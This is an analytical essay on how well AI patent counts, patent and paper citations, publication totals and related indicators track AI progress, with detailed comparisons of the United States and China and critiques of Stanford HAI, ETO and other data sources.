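For about two decades, Chinese local governments paid firms and universities to patent, sometimes more than the patent cost them, so a firm could profit from patenting an invention it never meant to use. In January 2021, China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by the middle of that year and to phase out payments for grants by 2025. Since patents are granted a few years after application, any effect on the grant count would have begun only recently. The slower growth in 2024 fits that timing, but one year's figure can't show whether it came from the end of subsidies or from changes in examination or demand for patents.

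Official targets also give officials and university managers in China a reason to favour AI patents over, say, furniture patents, regardless of the inventions' merits. The country's plan for 2021 to 2025 aimed for 12 "high-value" patents per 10,000 people, and a patent can qualify by belonging to a strategic emerging industry, a category that includes AI.

Six of the top 20 AI patent holders ranked in *Owning the Intelligence* are Chinese universities, which together hold 13,318 patents. Worldwide, educational institutions make up less than 3% of the holders but have 18% of the patents. In Europe, they have less than 3% of the patents. Universities rarely manufacture anything, so their patents are weaker evidence of products than companies' patents are.

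China's lead in AI patents is also smaller than its lead in patents overall. *Owning the Intelligence* shows this with *revealed comparative advantage*, a measure from trade economics that divides AI's share of a country's patents by AI's share of patents worldwide. A value below 1 means the country has a smaller share of the world's AI patents than of all patents worldwide. China scores 0.47 and the United States 5.15. AI makes up 1.5% of the Chinese patents and 8.6% of the American ones.

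Those scores need some caution. The study counts 14.7 million Chinese patents of all kinds, a total so large that it probably includes *utility models*, a cheaper form of protection that China grants without full examination. If few of the AI patents are utility models, the comparison makes China look less focused on AI than it is. Still, the direction of the result suggests that much of China's AI total comes from heavy patenting in general.

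Patent counts depend on which software inventions can legally be patented. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2014 *Alice* decision made it harder to patent an abstract idea that runs on an ordinary computer. The European Patent Office (EPO) excludes computer programs "as such" but accepts software with a technical effect. A neural network that controls a car's brakes would therefore be easier to patent than one that ranks job applicants, even if the second were the greater advance in machine learning. Lawyers word applications to fit these rules, and a court decision or new examination guideline can raise or lower the count without any change in research.

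### Patents held by model developers

The companies that release the largest number of notable models mostly aren't the ones with the most patents. The table combines the patent counts in *Owning the Intelligence* with Stanford HAI's counts of notable models.

| Organisation | AI patents granted, 2010–23 | Notable models, 2025 | Notable models, 2014–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 9,138 | At most 1 | At most 10 |
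| Tencent | 4,580 | At most 1 | At most 10 |
| Baidu | 4,372 | 1 | 13 |
| Google | 3,331 | 12 | 191 |
| Microsoft | 2,863 | At most 1 | 42 |
| Tsinghua University | 2,121 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI | Under 1,679 | 19 | 59 |
| Alibaba | Under 1,679 | 11 | 25 |
| Anthropic | Under 1,679 | 7 | 13 |

The upper limits come from rankings that list only the top 20 organisations. The patent ranking counts each legal entity separately, so it understates the totals of groups with several entities. A second Baidu company holds another 1,940 patents, and Alibaba's patents may also be split among several entities. OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies, and a patent they applied for in 2022 might well not have been granted by 2023.

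IBM holds nearly three times as many AI patents as Google but has produced at most a twentieth as many notable models since 2014. IBM has built large patent portfolios in computing for decades and earns licence fees from them. Other companies patent defensively, so that rivals who sue them for infringement can expect to be countersued. Both strategies reward a large portfolio more than a single excellent model.

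Secrecy lowers patent counts. Patent offices publish most applications, even those they later reject, so an applicant may reveal a method without getting a patent. A developer that offers its model only through an API can keep its training method secret. It would also struggle to enforce a patent on that method, since it can't see how competitors train their models. Robot makers have a harder time keeping mechanical designs secret, because anyone who buys a robot can take the gripper apart. Patent counts may therefore cover mechanical robotics better than the training of foundation models.

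### What forward citations add

A plain count gives a trivial patent the same weight as an important one, so analysts often count forward citations, which are citations from later patents. Stanford HAI finds that American patents received 51.9% of the citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. Japanese patents received 6.9%, South Korean patents 4.8% and European patents 4.2%.

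Stanford HAI contrasts the United States' 51.9% share of AI patent citations with its 12.1% share of patents, but the first figure covers patents from 15 years and the second only those from 2024, which have had little time to be cited. *Owning the Intelligence* gives a fairer comparison because it uses 2010 to 2023 for both shares. In that period the United States had nearly 47% of citations and about 19% of patents, so its share of citations was about 2.4 times its share of patents, compared with 4.3 times in Stanford HAI's figures.

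Some of this advantage comes from *home bias*, the tendency of patents to cite other patents from the same country. The next table uses the citations that *Owning the Intelligence* reports within a group of five economies.

| Economy | Citations received from the five | Share from home | Foreign citations per patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,042,017 | 73% | 3.5 |
| China | 634,169 | 93% | 0.2 |
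| Japan | 198,219 | 39% | 3.3 |
| South Korea | 119,129 | 41% | 1.9 |
| European Union | 119,061 | 16% | 6.0 |

Excluding domestic citations moves China from second place to last. It also puts the European Union first in citations per patent, partly because Europe makes so few of the world's patent citations that nearly all the patents that might cite a European one are foreign.

Citations from Japan, South Korea and the European Union allow a cleaner comparison of the United States and China because they exclude both countries' citations of their own patents. Patents from these three economies cite American AI patents 144,751 times and Chinese ones 17,221 times, a ratio of more than eight to one, although China has nearly three times as many patents to cite. Home bias can't explain that gap, but language might explain part of it, since a German engineer, for example, is more likely to find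 and read a patent in English than one in Chinese.

*Owning the Intelligence*, which uses an earlier edition of Stanford's dataset, reports that Chinese patents cite American ones 137,950 times and American patents cite Chinese ones 26,331 times. Stanford HAI's AI Index says instead that US filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. The AI Index probably has the direction reversed.

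Patent office practice also affects citation counts. American law requires applicants to disclose any relevant earlier work they know of, so American patents tend to have long reference lists. At the EPO, examiners choose most of the references. In the five-economy data, American patents make 45% of all citations, and four-fifths of those go to other American patents. If each American patent had half as many references, the US share of citations received would fall from 49% to 40%, and China's would rise from 30% to 38%. Differences in citation practice could therefore account for much of the apparent US lead, but they would not explain which patents Japanese, Korean and European applicants choose to cite.

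### Allowing for age and field

Citation counts put China at a disadvantage because citations take time to accumulate and its patents are newer on average. *Early identification of important patents through network centrality* (Mariani, Medo and Lafond, 2018) found that patents gather citations significantly more slowly than scientific papers do. It also found that a measure adjusted for patent age identified important patents earlier than a plain citation count did.

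One way to allow for age is to estimate the probability that a patent still has no citation after a given time. The *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which comes from medical research on survival, does this by multiplying together the results of successive periods:

*S*(*t*) = product over all citation times up to *t* of (1 − *d*/*n*)

Here *d* is the number of patents that receive their first citation at that time, and *n* is the number still uncited and under observation just before it. Suppose that 20 of 100 patents are cited in their first year, which leaves 80. Another 30 haven't had a full second year yet, so they drop out of the calculation. If 10 of the remaining 50 are cited in their second year, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% uncited after two years. A simple count would give 70%, because it includes the 30 newer patents as if they had gone two years without a citation.

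With this method, Stanford HAI estimates that 19% of American AI patents remain uncited in the long run, compared with 32% of Japanese, 35% of European, 42% of South Korean and 44% of Chinese ones. *Owning the Intelligence* finds about 15% for the United States, 37% for China and 40% for South Korea. In both sets of estimates, American patents are more likely to be cited than the others, even after adjusting for age. But the long-run part of the curve is based on patents about ten years old. China granted most of its AI patents more recently, so the estimate for China depends on the assumption that newer patents are as likely to be cited eventually as older ones.

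A difference in subject matter probably doesn't explain the gap. *Technological proximity* measures the overlap between two countries' patent portfolios by adding up the smaller of their two shares in each technology class. If one country has 60% of its AI patents in computing and 40% in vehicles, and another has 80% and 20%, their proximity is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The United States and China score 0.78 in *Owning the Intelligence*, so their AI patents cover broadly similar technologies. Denmark is the outlier in Stanford's chart, at 0.52 with the United States and 0.45 with China, because many of its AI patents concern wind turbines.

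The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Highly cited patents granted in artificial intelligence* (2026) adjusts for several of these problems by normalising citations for a patent's age, technology and office. It compares patents from 2010 with patents from 2021, using citations up to 2024. The newer patents therefore have only three years of citations, compared with 14 for the older ones, and early citations are a noisier indicator of lasting influence.

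Citations may not measure patent quality at all. *Owning the Intelligence* reports that Higham and co-authors (2021) compared common indicators of quality, including forward citations, renewals and the stock market's reaction to a grant, and found generally poor agreement among them about which patents were good. They concluded that quality has several dimensions and no single best measure. For example, a patent can be valuable to its owner because it blocks a competitor, even if other inventors learn nothing from it, while a patent on an idea that many inventors build on can earn its owner no money.

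### Foreign applications, renewals and grant rates

Other measures use the applicant's own spending or the examiner's decision instead of citations. Each has a blind spot that matters for AI.

| Measure | What it captures | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in several offices | The owner expects the invention to be worth the extra cost | Undervalues inventions meant for a large home market |
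| Renewal | The owner keeps paying fees to maintain the patent | Takes years, so it can't yet judge recent patents |
| Grant rate | Examiners accept the application | Varies with the office's rules and strictness |

Renewal is an attractive measure of a patent's value because a company has to decide repeatedly whether the patent is still worth the fee. In the United States, renewal fees are due three and a half, seven and a half and eleven and a half years after the grant. The first fee for a patent granted in 2024 is therefore due in 2027 or 2028, when the technique may already be obsolete. Large companies also renew whole portfolios without examining every patent, and subsidies can pay for renewals as well as applications.

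Stanford's dataset can't provide a grant rate because it contains only patent families with a grant. The AI Index doesn't publish renewal data or a count of only those inventions with applications abroad. Such a count would be particularly useful for China, since local subsidies have less influence on whether a company pays for translation and examination in Europe or the United States.

*Owning the Intelligence* concludes that European AI patents are few but rank among the best in the world. Its evidence is that they receive about as many citations in total as South Korea's, with less than half as many patents, and are first cited sooner than Japanese ones. Both comparisons rely on citations, so Higham and co-authors' objection fully applies to them. Europe also looks weak when companies are ranked by the number of AI patents they hold. None of the top 50 is European, and the highest-ranked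 European company, the Dutch firm Philips, is 60th with 956.

### Improvement rates predicted from patents

Researchers connected with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have claimed that the pattern of patent citations in a field can predict how quickly its technology improves. If that held for AI, patents would be evidence of performance as well as legal activity. The method would also avoid the problem of counting, because it relies on patents' position in the citation network rather than their number. *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (2024), which applies the method to AI, gives the example of magnetic resonance imaging, which had fewer patents than wind turbines (1,769 against 2,493) but improved much faster.

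The rate that the method tries to predict comes from records of physical performance. For microprocessors, the measure is the number of transistors on a chip. Performance *P* is assumed to grow exponentially:

*P*(*t*) = *P*(0) × e^(*Kt*)

The improvement rate *K* is the slope of the logarithm of performance plotted against time in years. For microprocessors, *K* is 0.363, so the number of transistors grows by a factor of e^0.363 = 1.44 each year and doubles every 1.9 years. This is roughly Moore's law, the observation that transistor counts double about every two years.

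*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains the underlying data, with 398 performance measurements for 30 technologies and citation measures for 5.26 million US patents granted from 1976 to 2015. To calculate a technology's score, Triulzi and Magee start with each patent's *centrality*, which measures how much of the flow of knowledge passes through the patent by counting the pairs of earlier and later patents it connects through chains of citations. If a patent builds, directly or indirectly, on three earlier patents, and four later ones build on it, it connects 3 × 4 = 12 pairs.

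The method then calculates the average centrality of the patents that each new patent cites. This version is available much sooner because a patent's own citations are listed when it is filed, while citations from later patents take years to accumulate. An older approach by Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, lacked that advantage. According to MIT News, their equation combined a field's average number of forward citations with the average publication date of its patents.

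Raw centrality would favour fields and periods in which people cite a lot. Triulzi and Magee therefore compare each value with those from 1,000 randomly rearranged versions of the citation network, and rank the result from 0 to 1 among patents from the same year. The average rank of a technology's patents is its score, *X*. The published estimates lie close to this curve:

*K* ≈ e^(6.17*X* − 4.83)

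Batteries have a score (*X*) of 0.441, which gives an estimated improvement rate of 0.12. Wireless communication has a score of 0.644, which gives a rate of 0.42. Raising the score by 0.1 multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.85. This may be because a field that builds on central inventions can draw on progress in many other fields.

### How accurate the predictions are

Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, report that centrality accounts for 64% of the variation in improvement rates among the 30 technologies. They chose it by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting an equation to a random half of the technologies and checking its predictions for the other half, using patents up to different years. Centrality was the most reliable of the measures they tried.

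The table shows eight of the 30 results.

| Technology | Measure of performance | Observed *K* | Estimated *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical communication | Bandwidth and distance per dollar | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Microprocessors | Transistors per chip | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Electronic computation | Calculations per second | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 0.29 | 0.12 |
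| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Milling machines | Power relative to accuracy | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid corn | Yield per acre | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The method separates fast technologies from slow ones fairly well, but its individual estimates are much rougher. Across all 30 technologies, the median error is a factor of about 1.5, and nine estimates are off by more than a factor of 2. The final equation was fitted to the same 30 technologies, so its errors could be larger for other technologies.

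Errors in a growth rate compound. Electronic computation, the closest of the 30 to AI, has an observed rate of 0.33, or a 27-fold improvement in ten years, but its estimated rate of 1.02 implies a 27,000-fold improvement. Even a typical error matters, since a rate of 0.3 gives a 20-fold gain in a decade and 0.45 gives a 90-fold gain.

Some of the observed rates rest on very few measurements, with five for 3D printing and seven for genome sequencing. The rates also depend on the choice of measure. The measure for aircraft is the number of passengers multiplied by speed, while the one for 3D printing combines speed, build volume, layer thickness, machine size and cost. When several quantities improve at once, their rates add up, so a measure that combines more quantities tends to show a higher rate. This may explain part of the difference between 3D printing (0.376) and aircraft (0.122).

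Changes in patenting habits can also distort the estimates. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) calculated separate rates from patents up to 2005 and up to 2013 because patenting practice in the field had changed between those years. AI patenting has changed far more since 2015.

### Applying the method to AI

None of the 30 technologies is AI or robotics. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) extended the estimates to 1,757 fields that together cover the US patent system, with rates from 1.9% to 228.8% a year. Each field groups inventions that serve the same function and use the same scientific principles. It makes sense that neither AI nor robotics appears as a field under its own name, since a welding robot and a language model have different functions and use different principles. The patents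 end in 2015, before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

*Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* estimates rates of progress for branches of applied and industrial AI. It identifies rule-based machine learning, multi-task learning, meta-learning (learning how to learn) and knowledge representation as important for future progress, especially in deep learning. Multi-task learning was a reasonable choice, since today's foundation models handle many tasks. Rule-based learning and knowledge representation are harder to justify, because the largest recent gains have come from training big neural networks on more data with more computing power.

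The study's stated motive is the lack of any precise way to measure and compare the performance of AI methods. For the same reason, there were no observed rates to check its AI estimates against, as there were for the 30 original technologies.

A proper test would need a performance measure with a true zero, because *K* is a rate of proportional growth. Transistor counts and METR's time horizon have a true zero, but the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't, because its zero is arbitrary. A time horizon that doubled every four months would have a *K* of about 2.1, more than three times the fastest observed rate among the 30 technologies. The equation would have to predict a value far outside the range it was built on. Its highest possible estimate, for a field whose patents all had a perfect score of 1, is about 3.8.

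The citation network also records only knowledge that passes from one patent to another. Recent AI ideas have often spread through papers, published code and downloadable models, and several leading developers hold few patents. If an influential method appears in a paper but never in a patent, the network does not show that the inventions building on it share a source. The score could therefore be too low for the fastest-moving part of the field and more accurate for industrial robotics, where companies patent more of what they build.

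## Counts of AI publications and citations

Publication counts cover much AI research that never leads to a patent. Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI publications for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024. These totals depend on which papers a database lists under computer science and which topics a program finds in their titles and abstracts. Language models have also made papers quicker to write, which makes the number of papers a less reliable measure of the amount of research.

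### From a database record to an AI paper

Stanford HAI bases its count on OpenAlex, a catalogue that the OECD's methodological note *OpenAlex* describes as the successor to the Microsoft Academic Graph. OpenAlex uses a model to sort publications into about 4,500 topics based on their title, abstract, journal and citations. Stanford HAI keeps only the publications in computer science.

A second program, the CSO Classifier, then picks out the AI publications. It uses the Computer Science Ontology, a hierarchy of about 15,000 research topics that software built from 16 million publications. Of these topics, 2,369 belong to AI. The classifier first looks for the names of topics in a paper's title and abstract. It then finds related topics that the text doesn't name by using word embeddings, which represent words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. Finally, it removes topics that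 don't fit with the others and adds broader ones, so a paper that mentions "convolutional neural networks" might also get the label "machine learning".

OpenAlex's records sometimes conflict on whether a paper appeared in a journal or at a conference. Stanford HAI's staff resolve these conflicts by matching the records to DBLP, a carefully maintained computer science bibliography. They date each paper by its most recent version, so a paper posted online in 2022 and published in a journal in 2024 counts toward 2024.

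Because the count covers only English-language computer science, it could miss a radiology paper about a neural network that finds tumours. Research that companies keep secret or describe only on their own websites is usually missing too.

### Growth since 2013

AI now accounts for 40.9% of the computer science publications in OpenAlex, according to Stanford HAI. The number of AI publications grew by an average of 8.8% a year from 2013 to 2024, but by only 6.3% in 2024. This slowdown may be partly due to papers that reach the database late. The AI Index's *Chapter 1* (2024), which used data from Georgetown University's CSET, reported growth of just 1.1% for its own final year, 2022.

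That edition counted more than 240,000 publications for 2022, in English and Chinese. The 2026 edition implies about 243,000 for 2023, in English only. The editions also use different classifiers, so the small difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of growth from 2022 to 2023.

Some percentages in the 2026 edition are also easy to misread. Machine learning is a topic of 195,890 of the 257,890 AI papers in the chart, or 76%. The text gives it as the topic of 37% of AI research, but 37% is its share of all topic labels, and an average paper has about two. In the text, journals published 62.8% of AI papers in 2024, but the chart's 124,000 journal papers are 48% of the total.

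### Papers without a country

Stanford HAI has no country for 39.3% of the papers in the 2024 count. An author may have left out the institution or written its name in a form that OpenAlex couldn't match. The table shows the recorded shares and what they would be if the papers without a country had the same mix of countries as the others.

| Country | Recorded share, 2024 | Share of papers with a known country |
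|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 29% |
| India | 7.6% | 12% |
| United States | 7.3% | 12% |

A paper can count toward several countries, yet the recorded shares add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all country entries rather than of papers. In a separate chart by world region, the unknown share is 37.3%.

Missing affiliation data can make a country's output appear to fall. Stanford HAI reports that the American share of AI papers fell by 3 percentage points in 2024. Allowing for growth in the total, this would mean that American researchers published about a quarter fewer AI papers than the year before. The share of papers with unknown affiliations jumped in the same year, which Stanford HAI attributes to a likely change in the database's records. Such a change is a much more plausible explanation than a sudden drop in American research.

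### A second count with a wider definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which CSET runs, counts AI papers from all disciplines. ETO trained its classifier on the subject tags on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers. According to CSET, an earlier version added Chinese papers that contained certain phrases. ETO's *Documentation* explains that Chinese policies have since made Chinese-language records hard to obtain, so its Research Almanac now covers only papers with an English title or abstract.

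ETO counts 459,932 AI papers with an author in China from 2019 to 2024 and gives China's share as 25%. That implies about 1.84 million papers worldwide, or an average of 307,000 a year, which is 19% more than Stanford HAI counts in its highest year.

The gap is probably larger for 2024 alone. Between 2019 and 2024, yearly output grew by 119% in China and 35% in the United States. If the world total grew by 80% at a steady rate, ETO's count for 2024 would be about 400,000, compared with Stanford HAI's 258,000.

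Much of the difference probably comes from disciplines outside computer science. ETO finds nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine over the six years, with growth of 213%, which suggests about 55,000 in 2024. If Stanford HAI counted none of those, they would explain more than a third of the gap, although OpenAlex presumably classifies some of them as computer science. The two classifiers also differ in what they count as AI, so their totals might differ even within computer science.

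The ranking of China, India and the United States is more certain than any of the totals because the sources agree on it more closely. If growth rates held steady, ETO's figures imply about 50,000 papers each for India and the United States in 2024 and about 110,000 for China. Stanford HAI's recorded shares also put India and the United States nearly level, with China at more than twice either.

Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) uses CSET's data but calculates the world total by adding up the country totals. A paper with authors in Britain and Japan therefore counts twice, and a paper with no known country is left out.

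### The missing robotics papers

Stanford HAI counts 5,010 robotics papers for 2024, or 1.9% of all AI papers. ETO counts 64,020 robotics papers from China alone between 2019 and 2024, or 26% of the world total. ETO's figures imply an average of about 41,000 robotics papers a year worldwide, about eight times Stanford HAI's count for 2024.

The two largest robotics conferences, ICRA and IROS, provide another check on Stanford HAI's count of robotics papers. If each had 1,500 papers on its programme, together they would make up 60% of the count, leaving about 2,000 for every other conference, journal and online repository in the world. Stanford HAI's attendance figures also suggest a larger field, though only roughly, because many people attend without presenting. In 2025, ICRA had 7,010 attendees and IROS had 8,000, or about three attendees for every robotics paper in the 2024 count. A proper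 test would be to look up every paper from the two programmes in Stanford HAI's data and record how many have the robotics label.

Some of the missing papers may be in OpenAlex under engineering, which Stanford HAI doesn't search. Others may be about motors or joints and not involve AI. ETO's broader count will include many of those, so the number of papers on AI for robots is probably between the two figures. Stanford HAI's 5,010 is far too low to be a count of all robotics research.

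ETO's data are better suited to comparing growth. From 2019 to 2024, robotics output grew by 86% in China, 14% in the United States and 1% in Japan. AI output grew faster in all three, by 119%, 35% and 14%.

### What citations add

A minority of papers receives most citations. ETO publishes separate figures for *top-cited* papers, the 10% of each year's papers with the most citations. About 16% of American AI papers are in this group, and they receive 74% of citations to American AI papers. The average of 33.9 citations per American paper is therefore a poor estimate of how many a typical one receives.

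The comparison between the United States and China depends on how far down the citation ranking one goes.

| Group of papers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, 2019–24 | 14% | 25% |
| Top-cited 10% of each year, 2019–24 | 24% | 33% |
| Stanford HAI's top 100 for 2024 | 46 papers | 41 papers |

China has a larger share of the top-cited papers than of all papers, but a smaller share of patent citations than of patents. The United States leads only among the 100 most-cited papers, where its count fell from 64 for papers published in 2021 to 46 for 2024, while China's rose from 33 to 41.

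Stanford HAI also assigns countries differently for the top 100. It uses the country where an organisation has its headquarters, so a paper from an American company's London laboratory would presumably count as American. This could explain some of the American lead.

The list also depends partly on staff judgment. Staff take the 150 most-cited papers of each year from OpenAlex, consult two other citation databases and reduce the list to 100 after a review. A country's count can change sharply from year to year. Australia had 2 papers on the list for 2023 and 14 for 2024.

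As with patents, differences in the age of papers distort national averages. Indian AI papers average 11.4 citations each in ETO's data, about a third of the American figure. But India's output more than tripled over the period, so a larger proportion of its papers are recent. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* also warns that citation data for recent years are probably incomplete. The top 100 for 2024 may look quite different in a few years, once papers that were slow to attract attention have gained more citations.

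### Whether companies publish less

Industry was credited with 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2021, 19 from 2022 and 6 from 2024. Stanford HAI calls this a sharp decline in industry's contributions, although companies now produce over 90% of notable models. The 2024 count leaves out at least one paper that a company contributed to, since Google alone contributed to seven of that year's 100 and Microsoft to five.

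Both figures can be right because Stanford HAI puts papers written jointly by companies and universities in a separate category. The six papers evidently come from industry alone, and at least one of Google's seven must have authors from outside industry. Company researchers may therefore be writing fewer influential papers, or writing more of them with academics. Counting every paper with at least one company author would help show which explanation is right.

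Industry still publishes some research. It accounted for 11.5% of the 2024 papers with a known type of institution, and 24.6% in the United States. But these shares include all companies, most of which don't develop leading models.

ETO's ranking of companies shows that the number of AI papers a company publishes has little to do with whether it builds frontier models. State Grid, China's main electricity grid operator, published 1,834 AI papers from 2019 to 2024, more than Meta (1,746) or Nvidia (1,614). OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the top ten, so each published fewer than 1,614. Citations distinguish State Grid from Meta much better than paper counts do, since State Grid's papers average 10.4 citations and Meta's average 112.2. But citation counts leave out methods that their developers never published.

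It is plausible that leading laboratories publish less, since many now withhold details of their models. The fall from 17 to 6 is weak evidence for this, because the counts leave out joint papers and the latest list is so recent. A better test would track papers per researcher at the same laboratories over time, since a company that doubles its staff could publish more papers while keeping a larger share of its work secret.

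If the best-funded developers don't publish their methods, papers will increasingly describe smaller models or outsiders' experiments with commercial ones. The total can still grow quickly, because thousands of researchers can test the same popular model. The count could include a thousand papers about how one company's chatbot answers medical questions and none about the work that made the chatbot possible.

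### Papers written with language models

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. Scientists who began using language models to draft papers then produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. An earlier version in the journal *Science*, *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), reports a large increase in all three preprint repositories the team examined.

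The researchers compared adopters with similar scientists who hadn't adopted language models, before and after the adopters began. They used a *fixed-effects* model, which compares each author with that author's own earlier output. A simple model of this kind is

ln(*y*) = *a* + *t* + β*x*

where *y* is the number of papers an author is expected to write in a given period, *a* is a constant for that author and *t* is a constant for that period. The variable *x* is 1 once the author has adopted language models and 0 otherwise, so adoption multiplies output by e^β. An increase of 23.7% corresponds to a β of 0.21, and one of 89.3% to a β of 0.64.

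The author's constant accounts for lasting differences, such as some scientists always having written more than others, and the period's constant accounts for changes that affect everyone. Neither accounts for a change in one author's circumstances at the time of adoption. For example, a scientist with three finished experiments to write up has a good reason to try a language model that month, but would have published more anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore describe the result as an association, and some of the increase may have other causes.

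If a quarter of authors adopted language models and each wrote 23.7% more papers (the lower estimate), total output would rise by about 6%, nearly as much as Stanford HAI's count rose in 2024. At the higher estimate of 89.3%, output would rise by about 22%. Stanford HAI's count shows no such surge, since its growth in 2024 was below the long-run average. Adoption may have been too gradual to stand out, or many of the extra preprints may not have been indexed yet.

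More papers don't necessarily mean more research. Suppose a scientist spends 1,500 hours a year on experiments and 500 on writing, and each paper takes 100 hours to write, so she publishes five papers a year. If a language model halves the writing time, she could divide the same experiments among ten papers, which would double the count without any additional research. She could instead keep writing five papers and spend the 250 hours saved on experiments, which would increase her research by 17%.

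Kusumegi and colleagues also examined 28,000 peer-review reports, and their results suggest that many of the extra papers are weak. They find that language models have reversed the usual relationship between complex writing and a paper's quality, and describe an influx of manuscripts that are "linguistically complex but substantively underwhelming". A paper used to be rough evidence of months of work on a problem, partly because writing it up took so long. As writing gets faster, the number of papers increasingly reflects how many researchers use language models and how well the models draft. The count may even rise because AI has improved, but it would then measure the models' writing rather than the research in the papers.

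### Topics, collaboration and the spread of methods

Publication data show what researchers work on better than they show how much researchers achieve. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 papers on large language models from 2019 to 2024, with yearly output growing by 886%, or almost tenfold. Writing aids can't explain growth that large, because the topic would still have grown about fivefold even if every author had produced 89.3% more papers by the end of the period.

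Publication counts can also be used to see who is taking up a topic. Research on autonomy, which includes self-driving technology and systems of cooperating machines, grew by 165% over the same period. Yearly output grew by 268% in China and 28% in the United States, and the two countries now have nearly equal shares of the six-year total. The companies that publish the most on autonomy include Bosch, BMW, Honda, Google and Nvidia. If a company hasn't yet released a product, its papers may be the earliest public sign of what it is working on.

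Author lists show collaboration directly, without requiring a judgment of a paper's importance. In Stanford HAI's list of the top 100 AI papers, the ten countries shown have a total of 119 entries for 2023 and 155 for 2024. Each paper counts once per country, so the increase reflects more collaboration between countries. The same analysis is much less reliable for all AI papers, because many have no known country.

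Paper counts also show when AI methods move into other disciplines, provided they aren't limited to computer science. Medical applications now make up about 10% of AI papers in ETO's data. American authors contributed to 21% of these medical papers and Chinese authors to 15%, although Chinese authors contribute to more AI papers overall. ETO counts a paper towards a subject if that subject is among the three that fit it best, so some of these papers may have only a loose connection to medicine. This rule is unlikely to explain why the number of medical AI papers more than tripled in five years, because it applies equally to every year.

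The spread of AI methods doesn't necessarily broaden research. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024) found that scientists who use AI in their research, rather than for writing, publish more and have more visible work. The study measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point, with similar papers close together, and calculating how widely a sample of papers was spread. Papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics and led to less follow-on work, which suggests that scientists mostly apply AI to problems that are already popular.

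## How far the indicators agree, and their use in forecasts

The main indicators of AI progress changed at very different rates in the latest year for which each has data, and the number of notable models fell.

| Indicator | Years compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI | 2024 to 2025 | +127.5% |
| Models uploaded to Hugging Face | 2024 to 2025 | +57% |
| AI projects on GitHub | 2024 to 2025 | +23.7% |
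| Industrial robots installed | 2024 to 2025 | +11% |
| Notable models released | 2024 to 2025 | −3% |
| Best Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score | End of 2024 to end of 2025 | +12.4 points |
| AI patents granted | 2023 to 2024 | +8.2% |
| AI papers in computer science | 2023 to 2024 | +6.3% |

The investment figure comes from Lynch and the GitHub figure from Stanford HAI.

### Why there is no common growth rate

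The best ECI score rose from 142.7 to 155.1, but the zero on Epoch's scale is arbitrary, so the percentage increase can't be meaningfully compared with the growth rates of patents and papers.

The model count covers one year's releases, while the best ECI score is a record that carries over from year to year. Even if a year had only one notable model, that model would raise the record if it scored higher than all earlier ones.

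The record rose by 16.5 points in 2024 and by 12.4 in 2025, so the pace of improvement fell, as did the number of models. This agreement is weak evidence that the two are connected. GPT-4's score, the starting point for the 2024 gain, has a 90% interval more than nine points wide. OpenAI also released o1 in December 2024, and a one-month delay would have moved some of that year's gain into 2025.

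Indicators for the same calendar year also relate to work from different periods. Many patents granted in 2024 describe inventions from before ChatGPT was released, while some of the money invested in 2025 will pay for models that don't exist yet.

### The United States and China

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Each row of this table answers a different question.

| Indicator | United States | China | Question it answers |
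|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | Who released more models that met Epoch's criteria? |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | Which office was first to grant more of the patents? |
| Citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% | Whose patents do later patents cite more? |
| AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | Where do more of the authors work? |
| Citations to AI papers, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | Whose papers do other papers cite more? |
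| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | Almost 38,500 | 354,000 | Whose factories added more robots? |
| Arena rating of best model, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | Whose best model do users prefer? |

China leads in four rows of the table and the United States in three, but that tally depends on which rows the table includes. Adding a row for the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, where the United States leads by 46 to 41, would tie the two countries at four each.

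Only the last row compares how well AI systems perform. Arena is a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Lynch puts the American lead at 2.7%, evidently based on the ratio of the two ratings. The zero point on Arena's scale is arbitrary too, so adding 1,000 points to both ratings would shrink the lead to 1.6% even though the votes stayed the same. The 39-point difference is more informative because it determines the leading model's expected share of votes. On the usual Elo scale, that share is 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, excluding ties.

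That is a small lead, but users' votes can reflect a model's style as well as its ability to solve hard problems. The figure also predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Lynch writes that American and Chinese models have swapped places at the top of the rankings several times since early 2025, but according to the description of the Arena chart on Stanford HAI's website, American models have led throughout. The two accounts may be based on different rankings.

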